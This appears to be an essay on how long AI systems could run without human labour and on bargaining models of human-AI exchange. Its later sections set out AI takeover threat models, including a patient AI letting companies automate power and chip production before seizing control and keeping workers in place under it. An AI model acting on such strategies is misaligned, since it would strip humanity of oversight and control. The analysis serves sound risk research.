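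Data centres can keep running for a time after the grid fails. Practical Engineering (2022) explains that telecommunications sites usually have batteries for four to eight hours, and that critical sites, including data centres, often have a generator with fuel for more than 24 to 48 hours. But people have to refill the tanks and check the oil. According to National Geographic, most untended generators would stop within a day or two, and backup generators have a failure rate of 40%. Fresh diesel would soon be scarce, because a refinery has to shut down if it loses 30% of its staff (*Models for managing the impact of an epidemic*, 2015). Some new AI data centres have their own gas turbines, which can run without the grid but still need gas from a pipeline. Together, these estimates suggest that a typical data centre would stop about three days after people stopped working.

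One alternative to the grid is solar panels with batteries and automatic controls, which could run unattended for weeks or perhaps years. The panels themselves last about 30 years. An AI system small enough to fit on a few chips could run on this supply if it had a robot to keep everything connected. A large AI data centre, which draws hundreds of megawatts day and night, would need tens of square kilometres of panels. An AI population might therefore survive the loss of the grid only if it were tiny.

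### Cooling, repairs and dead chips

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Pumps and fans carry the heat away under automatic control, and technicians clean the filters, treat the water and replace worn parts. If the cooling stopped altogether, the chips would switch themselves off within minutes to avoid damage.

It is much less certain how long a cooling system would run before it needed a technician, and the answer depends heavily on the design. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed data centre off the Orkney Islands, with a cable to the shore for power. When the company raised it two years later, it reported that the servers had failed at an eighth of the rate of similar ones on land. A data centre can therefore run for years untouched if engineers build it that way. Ordinary ones rely on staff, and Mulhall and colleagues cite surveys in which most data centres had trouble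 keeping critical operators and technicians before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. They also report that over 70% of the surveyed centres' outages were related to human error. Removing the staff would therefore prevent some faults, although it would also end repairs.

Chips wear out too, and for now people replace them. The best-known figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in 2024. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the company recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. That is about 17 interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs. Meta's count includes software bugs and network faults, so many of the interruptions did not involve a dead chip.

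Suppose that 9% of a fleet's working chips fail permanently each year, which is about half the rate of interruptions. This figure is an assumption. If nobody replaces the failed chips, the share still working after *t* years is 0.91 to the power *t*. A fleet of 100,000 chips would fall to 91,000 after one year, about 75,000 after three, about 52,000 after seven, and 11,000 roughly 16 years after that.

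More recent figures leave the rate very uncertain. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If none of that hardware came back, half of it would be gone in about three years at the lower rate and in little more than one at the higher. But IBM's figure covers failures that technicians normally repair, so it overstates how fast chips fail permanently. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, an AI supercomputer, and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20% spare capacity to cope with failures. That projection reflects how much of a fleet is out of action while technicians are there to fix it, rather than permanent loss. The research group AI Impacts puts the working life of a GPU at five to seven years.

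The example also assumes that hardware fails at the same rate every year, whereas it tends to fail most when it is new and when it is old. AI systems could slow the decline by running the chips cooler and taking parts from dead machines. Cotra points out that they could also make their own code more efficient, so more copies fit on the same hardware. If each chip could run twice as many copies after seven years, half the chips could support the same AI population as before.

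Hardware failures would disrupt training sooner than ordinary use. The chips in a large training run work in lockstep, so one failure can halt them all, and *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips at a time. Without technicians, AI systems might therefore keep running for years after they could no longer train large successors.

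### Factories, mines and know-how

Replacing the chips would require a chip industry. AI Impacts calls the chip supply chain one of the most complicated ever created, with only a few important firms at each step and the steps spread around the world. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips.

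Machines already do much of the routine work in these factories. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, thinks people are still there mainly because machines break down and each has its own quirks. He made this argument in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra that *Asterisk* magazine published in June 2026. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know, for example, which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Such tacit knowledge is hard to write down, and engineers learn it through apprenticeship and experience.

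Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI systems in what these workers know, because chips are scarce and automating their production would be profitable. Cotra adds that AI systems may also become good enough learners to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Both replies concern future systems. AI Impacts argues that even robots with hands as good as ours would have to learn the particular skills, just as most people would, though they have the hands for chipmaking.

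AI systems might not have to copy today's chip industry, which developed to make chips cheaply rather than to be easy to rebuild. Electron-beam machines draw circuits line by line, which is far too slow for mass production, but they are easier to build than the best lithography machines. An AI population could tolerate slow production for as long as its existing chips kept working.

Mining and transport are harder to automate completely because the work is spread out. Driverless trucks already operate in some mines, but Lee argues that robots may do 99% of a job and still need a person on site for the rest, so a job at a mine in Chile would need a person in Chile. His other examples include logging, climbing poles to replace fibre-optic cable, and wriggling through crawl spaces to connect it.

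How soon a halt in mining would affect AI systems depends on the material. Losing gas wells and coal mines would affect them within days or weeks, because power plants burn these fuels. Losing metal and quartz mines would affect them only after manufacturers had used up their stocks, and then only as existing chips wore out. When a hurricane closed the quartz mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, in autumn 2024, chipmakers kept producing from their stocks.

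### Why the shortest dependence binds

These time scales differ enormously, as a rough list shows. The figures combine the estimates above with some guesswork about cooling.

| Work that stops | How long AI systems could go on |
|---|---|
| All grid operation and fuel supply, without warning | About a day, then one or two days on generators |
| Most grid operation, with warning and a few staff left | Weeks to months, longer near hydroelectric dams |
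| Refuelling of nuclear plants | Up to 18 to 24 months |
| Maintenance of cooling and buildings | Probably weeks or months, or years if the design allows for it |
| Replacement of failed chips | About seven years until half are gone, at 9% a year |
| Chip fabrication, and mining for it | No loss until spare chips run out, then as in the row above |

If people stopped all this work at once, only the shortest of these times would matter. A typical data centre would lose power after three days, and in that time a fleet of 100,000 chips failing at 9% a year would lose fewer than 80. The rest would still work but have no electricity. The seven-year figure therefore gives little reason for reassurance or worry unless something else keeps the power on.

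The chips and stored software of AI systems would survive a power failure, and someone could switch them on again later. An AI population could also deal first with the needs that would stop it soonest without people. If robots could keep the power and cooling going, the seven-year decline of the chips would become the main limit on how long it could run without people.

How long each replacement would take also matters. If AI systems lost the world's chip factories, they would have years to rebuild them, but Lee guesses that rebuilding could take decades, so they might not finish in time. For the grid, AI systems would have days at most to replace work that people now do in thousands of places.

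### Yamakawa's list of technologies

In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Hiroshi Yamakawa (2024) tried to judge how hard it would be for AI systems to take over all this work. He listed 21 technologies they would need to survive without people. Some concern hardware, such as self-repair, spare parts and self-replication. Others concern energy, sensing, learning and communication. He assembled the list in conversation with ChatGPT, adding his own knowledge.

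He then asked language models to rate the difficulty of each technology from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 meant a few months to several years of work, 3 meant a few decades, and 5 meant possibly more than a century. The models rated each technology four times: for AI systems with people helping on site, with people helping remotely, on Earth without help, and in space without help.

In four of the five runs, the difficulty ratings rose as human help decreased. Self-replication, acquiring resources and the ability to develop ethical standards were rated among the hardest. Yamakawa concludes from these runs that, at the current level of technology, AI systems would probably need more than a hundred years to become fully independent of human support, and that help from people could shorten this considerably. The fifth run, with Google's Gemini, reversed the order, rating most of the technologies easiest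 for AI systems alone in space, at 2.5 (within a few decades).

The ratings are weak evidence. The models were trained on much the same texts, so agreement between four runs is weaker evidence than agreement between four engineers, and one of the two Gemini runs contradicted the other. Yamakawa warns against trusting the ratings too much. He dates all five runs to 19 July 2023, months before Google released Gemini, so at least some of the dates must be wrong. Whatever the correct dates, the models were early ones, and their training data on robotics and AI is well out of date.

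His list is more useful than his dates because it separates software, where AI systems could speed up their own research, from hardware, where experiments take as long as the physical processes do. The comparison between helped and unhelped AI systems is also plausible, regardless of how reliable the ratings are. People build the robots, factories and power stations that AI systems would use to replace them, so for now AI systems depend on people even to become independent.

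### How many people, and which ones

"AI needs humans" can mean several things. It matters how many people AI systems need, how skilled those people must be, whether they are willing to do the work, and how easily others could replace them.

Cotra guessed in the *Asterisk* debate that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed, though neither had a count to rely on. The number depends heavily on which supporting workers are included, since the people who run power stations need food, water and doctors. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that the basic functioning of American society requires 27 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval of 14 to 48 million. Their lower figure includes only about 2.3 million in energy and telecommunications, compared with 5.7 million in food and agriculture. Their estimate concerns keeping people alive in a pandemic,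 but any count for AI would also have to settle which supporting workers to include. A small AI population would also need fewer people than the present one.

Skill can matter more than numbers. The 82 operators in New York were a tiny workforce, but a company can't train replacements in a week. By contrast, Cotra and Lee discuss workers who need hands and eyes but hardly any expertise, because they wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what an AI system tells them. Lee thinks this could work a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. He still expects it to take tens of millions of people, while Cotra can imagine thousands working alongside millions of robots.

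Lee also doubts that people would tolerate such an arrangement. Pay might persuade many of them, since most people who maintain power lines today don't ask what the electricity is for. Yamakawa suggests that people might accept working for AI systems if the knowledge they got in return improved their lives, but he worries about forced labour. AI Impacts points out that cooperation would be harder to secure from everyone in a worldwide supply chain than from a small group chosen for the purpose.

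Jobs differ in how easily one worker can replace another and in how much harm a few absences do. A water-treatment plant can spare few workers, because about 90% of its staff are critical, according to *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic*. If AI systems needed a million people but could choose them from a hundred million, no single group could do much by refusing to work. A group of 500 engineers could halt the systems, though, if the systems needed them and nobody else could do their jobs.

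Cotra would like someone to map in detail how AI systems are made and powered, including how far TSMC has automated its factories and how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems at all. She would then track these numbers over time. For judging the risk of an AI takeover, she says, it matters whether AI systems need a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once they need only thousands or hundreds, a small group who helped them willingly or under coercion might be enough to keep them running.

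## When dependence gives bargaining power

Even workers whom nobody could replace might not get good terms from the AI systems that relied on them. They could threaten to withhold their work, but their terms would also depend on how each side would fare if cooperation ended.

### Sensitivity and vulnerability

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye drew the standard distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). Sensitivity is how quickly and how badly a change on one side harms the other before it can adjust. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after it has found the best substitutes. In their example, two countries each import 35% of their oil, so a price rise hurts both. If one can switch to domestic fuel at moderate cost and the other can't, they are equally sensitive, but the second is more vulnerable.

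Keohane and Nye were writing about states, but their distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability also applies to AI systems. If every chip factory closed tomorrow, AI systems could go on working for years, so their sensitivity to the loss would be low. Their vulnerability would be high if rebuilding the factories took decades, as Timothy Lee guesses. A data centre could stop within days of losing the tanker drivers who bring diesel to its backup generators, but its owners could find other drivers, so its sensitivity would be high and its vulnerability low.

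Keohane and Nye thought vulnerability mattered more for power, since a threat gives little leverage if its target can soon find a way around it. That is reasonable for states, which usually outlast an interruption in trade. An AI system that lost its electricity three days into an interruption might never get to use its substitutes, so sensitivity could matter more for AI systems than it does for states.

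In chapter 7 of *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz defines interdependence as mutual vulnerability rather than mere sensitivity. Two parties are interdependent if breaking off relations would harm them about equally. If it would harm one much more, that party is simply dependent on the other. Waltz concludes that the United States and the Soviet Union were less interdependent than the great powers had been before 1914, because so much of each country's economic activity was domestic.

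On this definition, humans and AI systems are not yet very interdependent. AI systems need people for almost everything, while people managed without AI systems until recently. If AI systems came to run hospitals, banks and power grids while people still made the chips those systems run on, the two would be closer to mutual vulnerability. The vulnerability would become more one-sided again if AI systems later learned to make the chips.

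### Whether the less dependent side gets its way

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how governments can turn trade into power. His "supply effect" is the strength a country gains by importing goods it needs, such as materials for war. Today's efforts to make semiconductors at home and stockpile rare earths reflect the same concern with securing supplies, according to an article on interest.co.nz, a New Zealand financial news site. His "influence effect" is the power a country gains over its partners because it can threaten to stop trading with them. In the late 1930s more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's, so ending that trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more.

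Keohane and Nye built on Hirschman in their account of asymmetrical interdependence, in which both sides would lose from a break but one would lose more. They argued that the less dependent side can often use this difference to get its way on other matters.

*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, a 1988 article in *International Organization*, uses bargaining theory to show that political influence does not follow from asymmetric dependence alone. The side that needs the trade less can use its advantage to get a better price. But once it has the best price its position allows, it has no bargaining power left to extract political concessions. It can then obtain them only by giving up some of its economic gains. Such a deal has to leave both sides better off than bargaining over the trade alone would, and whether one exists does not depend on which side is more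 dependent. Germany did pay its eastern European suppliers more than the world price, although Hirschman denied that such subsidies were necessary for influence.

Suppose people supply AI systems with electricity and already charge as much as the systems would pay. If people also want the systems to accept inspections, they will have to lower the price or offer something else. The argument assumes that each side knows what the other wants and what it could do without, which is a strong assumption for states and a stronger one for AI systems. It is still a useful warning against counting the same leverage twice.

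### A model of exchange between humans and AI

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies bargaining theory directly to AI. Mutualism is biologists' word for a relationship that leaves two species better off than they would be without each other. Some economists and heads of AI companies hope humans and AI systems will have such a relationship because they will need each other, whatever the AI systems care about. Mohseni asks when they could be right.

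The model has a human population and an AI population, and they divide one unit of resources. Its main quantities are:

- *x*, the share of the resources that humans get, leaving 1 − *x* for the AI;
- θ, the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its productivity it keeps if humans stop cooperating, from 0 to 1;
- *x̄*, the smallest share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going;
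- *x*<sub>h</sub>, the share that leaves humans exactly as well off as they were before AI;
- γ, the AI's cost of conflict, meaning the output it would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce.

In Mohseni's calculations, the human payoff is 1 − e<sup>−*sx*</sup>, where *x* is the share of resources humans hold and *s* is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, *x* and *s* are both 1, so the payoff is 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.632. AI raises *s*, so humans can reach the same payoff with a smaller share. The share they need, *x*<sub>h</sub>, is 1/*s*, because the payoff is the same when *sx* equals 1.

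The AI's output is its capability, κ, times the share of resources it keeps, as long as humans get at least *x̄*. If humans get less, their work stops and the AI produces only a fraction θ of that amount.

Now suppose that the AI is indifferent to humans and gives them resources only to pay for what they provide. On its own it would keep everything and produce θκ. In a deal that kept human work going, it would produce κ(1 − *x*). It therefore gains from the deal only if *x* is less than 1 − θ. Humans gain only if *x* is more than *x*<sub>h</sub>, and the share has to be at least *x̄* or their work stops. A share that meets all these conditions exists only while

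θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*<sub>h</sub>).

With *s* = 4 and *x̄* = 0.1, humans need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. This is more than the tenth that keeps their work going, so exchange can benefit both sides only while θ is below 0.75. At θ = 0.5, any human share between 0.25 and 0.5 would benefit both. With a share of 0.4, the AI produces 60% of its maximum instead of the 50% it could manage alone, and the human payoff rises from 0.632 to about 0.80. At θ = 0.8, the AI would give up at most a fifth of the resources, and humans would get a payoff of about 0.55, less than they had before AI.

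With *s* = 10, humans need only a tenth of the resources, and the limit on θ rises to 0.9. The same fifth of the resources now gives them about 0.86. Making humans even more productive would not raise the limit, because they would still need a tenth of the resources to keep working.

### Why capability drops out

The AI's capability does not appear in the condition because greater capability multiplies what the AI can produce with people and what it can produce without them by the same factor. At θ = 0.5 and a human share of 0.4, an AI with a capability of 1 gets 0.6 if it accepts and 0.5 if it refuses. An AI a thousand times as capable gets 600 if it accepts and 500 if it refuses, so it has the same reason to accept.

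Capability may still matter a lot, because more capable AI systems would probably be better at replacing people. Mohseni assumes that θ rises with capability but does not derive this from the model. If new kinds of work for people keep appearing, as some economists expect, θ need not reach 1. An AI that was brilliant at research but had no robots could also be highly capable but have low independence. Judging by Una's estimates for the power grid, θ for today's AI systems would fall close to 0 within a week if everyone stopped work at once.

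Humans can also have leverage over an AI that does not need them, if they can damage it. The term γ represents this leverage. An indifferent AI will accept a deal that leaves humans above their old standard only if 1 − θ + γ is greater than *x*<sub>h</sub>. With *s* = 4 and θ = 0.9, dependence contributes 0.1 and *x*<sub>h</sub> is 0.25, so γ would have to be above 0.15.

γ is measured as a share of what the AI can produce, so it falls as the AI becomes more capable if the amount humans can destroy stays the same. If humans could destroy 20 units of output, γ would be 0.2 for an AI that could produce 100 units and 0.002 for one that could produce 10,000. A relationship based only on this kind of threat would not be mutualism, because the AI would do better if humans did not exist.

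### Bad terms from an AI that needs people

Even if a mutually beneficial deal exists, humans may not get it. In Mohseni's model, bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, and for humans this can be less than they had before AI. They might lose a war, or the AI might outbid them for land, energy and materials. The human cost of conflict, δ, is the fraction of their old payoff that they would lose if talks failed.

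The model also gives the AI bargaining power *p*, between 0 and 1, which stands for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. As *p* approaches 1, the AI can in effect make a final offer. It then gives humans either the share that keeps them working or just enough to match what they would get if talks failed, whichever is larger.

Suppose θ is 0, so the AI can produce nothing without people. Let *s* be 4 and *x̄* be 0.1 again, and suppose that if talks failed, humans would lose half the payoff they had before AI, leaving them with about 0.316. A tenth of the resources gives them about 0.330, so they would rather accept it than refuse, and the AI keeps the other nine tenths. Humans end up with about half their earlier payoff, even though the AI depends on them completely.

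This can happen without anyone fighting, cheating or breaking a promise. Both sides prefer the agreement to having none, and economists would call it efficient because no other division would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Humans would still have been better off if the AI had never existed. Egypt's peasants were in a similar position under the mamluks after the Black Death.

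Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. A mutually beneficial deal existed for 62.3% of them, but bargaining with an indifferent AI left both sides better off for only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they don't measure how likely either outcome is. They do show that bargaining power can matter about as much as dependence within the model. In a separate example, Mohseni raises the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power together, along with the human cost of conflict. Exchange stops benefiting humans when θ is about 0.34, although it could in principle benefit them until θ reached 0.67.

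The extreme case, with θ at 0 and *p* close to 1, is open to doubt. The model lets the two vary separately, but *p* partly represents patience, and an AI whose power would fail in three days can't wait long. However, an AI might be content to wait as stored software if it expected someone to switch it on again. The 1988 article on interdependence notes that the side with less need may also be more impatient. People who relied on AI systems to run their hospitals might well give in first, even if the AI systems had more to lose in the end.

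### Competing suppliers and chokepoints

Mohseni's first results treat humanity as a single party that can refuse to cooperate. In practice, AI systems would deal with particular companies, governments and workers, and might be able to choose among them.

Suppose several identical groups can each supply something the AI needs. Each names its price, and the AI buys from the cheapest. If one group asks for more than it would get without a deal, another can ask for slightly less and win the business. The groups undercut each other until the winner gets only what it would have had without a deal, which in the model is less than it had before AI. This happens however much the AI depends on what they supply.

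A group that controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere keeps its leverage. ASML, which makes lithography machines, is close to this position, but people who would carry out instructions an AI system gave them through an earpiece are not. Workers can try to create a chokepoint by acting together, much as a trade union does when it calls a strike. But a worldwide union of everyone who could maintain a power line would be hard to organise, and an outsider can easily recruit some people against others, as the East India Company did with bankers and soldiers in Bengal.

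Mohseni considers a case where 5% of humanity controls what the AI depends on. With an indifferent AI, this elite stays better off than before AI until θ reaches about 0.92. But when θ is 0.5, the rest stay better off than before only if the AI gives their welfare a weight of at least 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mohseni also assumes that the rest bargain less effectively and would lose more in a conflict. Without those two assumptions, they would stay better off at θ = 0.5 even with an indifferent AI, so the example mainly shows how much the distribution of leverage could matter.

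Proposals to control AI through chips and data centres may preserve human leverage over AI, but they give that leverage to the people who hold the chips, and everyone else has to hope that they use it well. If AI systems competed for human partners, the human share could rise, though never above 1 − θ.

### The comparative-advantage objection

The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that, because of comparative advantage, there may be plenty of well-paid work for humans even if AI becomes better at every task. Computing power is limited, so using it for one job means not using it for another. It can therefore make economic sense to leave some jobs to people, even if AI would do them better.

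Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing to produce either 100 units of research or 10 meals, while a person can produce 5 meals in an hour and hardly any research. The AI is better at both. But if the person cooks 5 meals, the AI saves half an hour of computing, which can produce 50 units of research. An hour of the person's work is therefore worth up to 50 units of research to the AI.

The person may still not earn enough to live on, because food, housing and land use up resources that could otherwise run computers. If the resources that support the person for an hour could run 0.4 hours of computing instead, the AI gives up 40 units of research to support them, and employing the person is worthwhile. If chips improve and the same resources could run 0.6 hours, the AI gives up 60 units. The person still has a comparative advantage in cooking, but the AI would do better to use the resources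 for computing and cook the meals itself.

Mohseni answers Smith in much the same way. Comparative advantage means that people add something to what the AI produces, so θ is below 1. Mutualism also requires that what people add be worth more than the share they need. Smith himself allows for an exception if energy can be turned into computing, since starving people to make more AI might then be profitable.

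When tractors and motor vehicles spread in the United States, horses could still do some jobs comparatively well, but few of those jobs were worth the cost of feeding a horse, and most of the country's horses and mules disappeared. People, unlike horses, can own property, vote and strike, so the comparison works only for the value of their labour, but it does show that being useful for something is not enough to give bargaining power.

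### How much depends on the assumptions

The result about exchange holds for any way of dividing the gains, because it compares what each side would get in a deal with what it would have without the other. It does depend on how much the AI values extra resources. In the model, each extra unit is worth as much to the AI as the last, so the AI loses something it values whenever it leaves a unit to humans.

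If each extra unit of resources were worth less to the AI than the last, it could give humans a larger share and still gain. Suppose its output rose with the square root of the resources it kept. It would then gain from any deal in which humans got less than 1 − θ², rather than 1 − θ. With *s* = 4 and *x̄* = 0.1, the limit on θ would be about 0.87 instead of 0.75. At θ = 1 exchange would still fail, because the AI would get nothing for what it gave up. An AI that needed only a small part of the world's resources and had no use for the rest could leave people alone without losing anything.

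Mohseni makes a stronger assumption, which he calls the premise of insatiable goals, for a separate claim about AI systems that no longer need humans. If the AI always values further resources, and values them more as it becomes more capable, it must give human welfare more and more weight to leave humans enough. With *s* = 4, the minimum weight is 0.80 for an AI with a capability of 10 and above 0.99 for one with a capability of 1,000. The exact numbers depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. If human productivity grew as fast as the AI's capability, the weight required could stay well below 1.

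The choice of baseline matters too. Mohseni asks whether humans are better off than before AI, because that is what people who hope for mutualism promise. Someone who cared mainly about survival could accept a much lower standard, which an AI would meet by paying people just enough to keep working. Someone who cared about fairness might want humans to get a larger share than they need to maintain their old standard of living. Mohseni also accepts that if humans would lose nothing when bargaining failed, they would keep what they had before AI, even if the AI neither needed nor cared about them.

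Treating θ as a single number hides how soon the loss of each human input would affect AI systems, which may be the most important practical detail. Losing grid operators would affect them within days, but losing chip suppliers would affect them only after years. Human leverage would therefore depend on the period both sides had in mind. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires humans, which is close to the map Cotra wants.

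### Dependence without bargaining

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a partly similar conclusion with a different argument. In its model, AI systems copy themselves, vary and compete, and the kinds that reproduce fastest become more common. The systems do not bargain, and they do not have to understand that they need people.

An AI system in this model can either spend some of its resources on helping humans or spend everything on making copies of itself. Helping leaves fewer resources for copying, and dependence on humans does not by itself make helping worthwhile. If helpful systems make humanity richer and humanity then supports all AI systems equally, the selfish ones free ride, since they get the same support without helping.

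AI systems that share software and infrastructure can all fail together, and they may then need people to restore them. If people first restore the systems that have helped them, being helpful works like insurance. A helpful family of AI systems gives up some growth in normal times but recovers better after a disaster, so over many generations it may outgrow less helpful rivals.

Dependence gives people bargaining power only if they are good enough at telling helpful systems from selfish ones and AI systems rely enough on people to restore them. If people's judgement is too poor, selection favours no helpfulness at all, even among systems that cannot restore themselves. If AI systems are good enough at restoring themselves, even perfect judgement does not help.

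Both conditions can gradually disappear. AI systems may invest in restoring themselves, and their numbers may grow until the limited help that people can give is spread too thinly to matter. Lo and Zhao find that if the systems can keep growing without that help, the incentive to earn it can disappear, even though its scarcity might be expected to make it more valuable. On the human side, checking which systems deserve help takes effort, but everyone enjoys the benefits, so people who leave the checking to others do better. If enough people do so, nobody is left to reward the helpful systems.

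AI systems that help people somewhat may also not help them enough. In their model, selection can favour AI systems that still do people some good but harm them more as AI becomes more numerous, so that the human population shrinks. But when AI systems cannot restore themselves, a shrinking human population leaves them more exposed to failures, and the number of AI systems falls too. Under the model's assumptions, AI then cannot drive humanity to extinction. Complete dependence gives people some protection even if nobody bargains, but it does not guarantee them a good life, just as Mohseni's fully dependent AI may pay them only enough to keep them working.

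Both models are theoretical, and neither rests on measurements of how AI systems treat people they need. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that humans and AI systems can settle into stable coexistence if they complement each other. But governance helps keep the relationship stable in that model, and simulations with too little of it can end with one side dominating the other. This conclusion therefore depends on somebody being able to make and enforce rules for both sides.

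## Whether mutual need would replace balancing

People who expect humans and AI systems to need each other often hope that the two will trade instead of fight. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Mohseni quotes, writes that when AI complements human labour, people stay indispensable and so keep their bargaining power in politics as well as at work. Brynjolfsson is not writing about Waltz, but the same hope suggests an objection to applying Waltz's theory to AI:

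1. Humans and AI systems perform different functions.
2. Each side needs what the other does.
3. Actors that need each other lose more by fighting than by dividing the work.
4. So politics between humans and AI systems would concern the terms of exchange, not balancing.

Writers on AI have defended some of these steps, but the whole chain is an inference from their work and Waltz's. The last step also relies on the unstated assumption that actors who bargain over terms have stopped balancing.

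### Different functions

Salib and Goldstein (2026) write in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people now have the advantage in physical tasks and AI systems in digital ones. People are much better at handling objects, even at folding laundry, while computers overtook them long ago at structured tasks such as chess.

People do both cognitive and physical work, which is a problem for premise 1. They write software, prove theorems and draft contracts, as AI systems do, though often more slowly. By Waltz's test, that difference in speed is a difference of capability. Humans and AI systems differ in function in physical work, because AI systems do hardly any of the mining, building and repair. Humanity is therefore rather like one of Waltz's states, which does every job for itself with varying success, and AI systems are the specialists.

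This weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. The argument requires only that one side do some essential work that the other doesn't, and today there is plenty of such work. Salib and Goldstein do not expect the division between physical and digital work to last very long, but they think it could take a long time for AI systems to become more efficient than people at every valuable task, since training data for some work may be hard to get and robots may stay clumsier than human hands.

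### A lopsided need

AI systems would stop running within days if all humans stopped working, whereas humanity managed without AI until recently and could do so again, though it would be worse off.

People would want much of what they could get from AI systems, but humanity could survive without it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI system offers a vaccine or a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Going without the cure would be terrible for the patients, but it would leave humanity no worse off than it was. The AI system, however, needs computing power to pursue any goal.

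Even if people come to need AI, they may not need any particular AI system. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system that shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement that would share 80%. The owner would do better to switch off or retrain the first system, however much the owner's business relies on AI. Human dependence on AI in general therefore gives a misaligned system little protection.

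A defender of premise 2 can answer that a safe replacement may not be available. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that if essential institutions rely on the same models and infrastructure, they may fail together. Every model a hospital could buy might then have the same fault. Premise 2 could also become truer with time, as hospitals, banks and power companies lose the staff who know how to work without AI.

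At present, though, mutual need gives AI systems much more reason to avoid a fight than it gives people, so people could start one even if AI systems wanted to avoid it. This imbalance also makes the AI systems' own restraint less reliable, because needing people restrains an AI system only if it expects them to go on supplying what it needs. Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment will not deter a misaligned system that already expects its owner to switch it off.

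### Whether fighting costs more than dividing the work

In one sense premise 3 is obvious, since almost every war destroys something that the two sides could have shared. Salib and Goldstein give the example of two sides disputing a stock of resources. A war would destroy 20% of it and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better with any agreement that gave each more than 40%. If they trade with each other, they would also lose their future gains from trade by going to war.

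But wars still happen, because two sides may disagree about who would win, or neither may trust the other to keep an agreement. In other work that Mohseni cites, Goldstein argues that both problems are unusually likely between humans and AI systems.

Some evidence suggests that trade makes violence rarer. Salib and Goldstein cite a study finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review of research on states counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. The Indian traders and Israeli voters lived under governments with police and courts, where Waltz would expect trade to be safe. The studies of states are a closer comparison with anarchy, and they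 suggest that trade tends to go with peace, with large exceptions such as the outbreak of war in 1914.

Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, goes much further and argues that killing all humans, starting from a society like ours, would be suicide for an AI. He is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who has warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Heninger replies that both sides can lose a war. If everyone died, nobody would be left to run the power plants or make the chips that the AI needs to keep going.

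The AI might learn to do all this work itself. Heninger accepts that it could, but he thinks it could not be confident of success without testing its skills. Killing everyone before testing them would put its whole future at risk. But people would probably notice the tests, because a chip factory is much harder to hide than an AI system's aims.

That last step is weak, because the tests need not be secret. Companies have commercial reasons to automate power stations, mines and chip factories, and they would run most of the tests themselves. A patient AI system could let people teach it each job, pay for the robots and check the results. Heninger says that asking an AI to prove it could recreate itself would be an obviously dangerous request, but different companies can each ask for one part of that proof, such as an automated power station or an automated chip factory. The AI also would not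 have to keep the whole world's industry going. One site with electricity, a large stock of chips and enough robots might be sufficient at first.

Waiting is risky for the AI too, since its owners may replace it in the meantime. So the possibility of waiting makes Heninger's argument depend on timing but does not refute it, and people are protected only until the AI is ready.

His argument also assumes that the AI wants to survive. Heninger defends this by saying that an AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, while one without such goals has less reason to seize the world's resources. This is persuasive for most goals, but an AI whose only aim was to reduce the pollution people cause might achieve it by killing everyone, and it would not have to exist afterwards. Heninger himself observes that some people commit murder-suicide.

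A more serious gap is that an AI could win without killing everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses all meaningful influence over its long-term future and has no realistic way to regain it. People might survive and even be well off. Disempowerment could also begin without a disaster, if people handed over one decision after another until they could not take them back.

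An AI that took control would not destroy itself by doing so if it kept the power-station staff at work. Heninger thinks it would struggle to enslave or persuade everyone it needed, because there are so many of them and they are so widely scattered. But rulers do not usually have to win over each worker. After most military coups, the power stays on because the engineers keep going to work under the new government. An AI system that controlled a government, or had the support of one, might inherit its workforce in much the same way.

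### Terms of exchange and the balance of power

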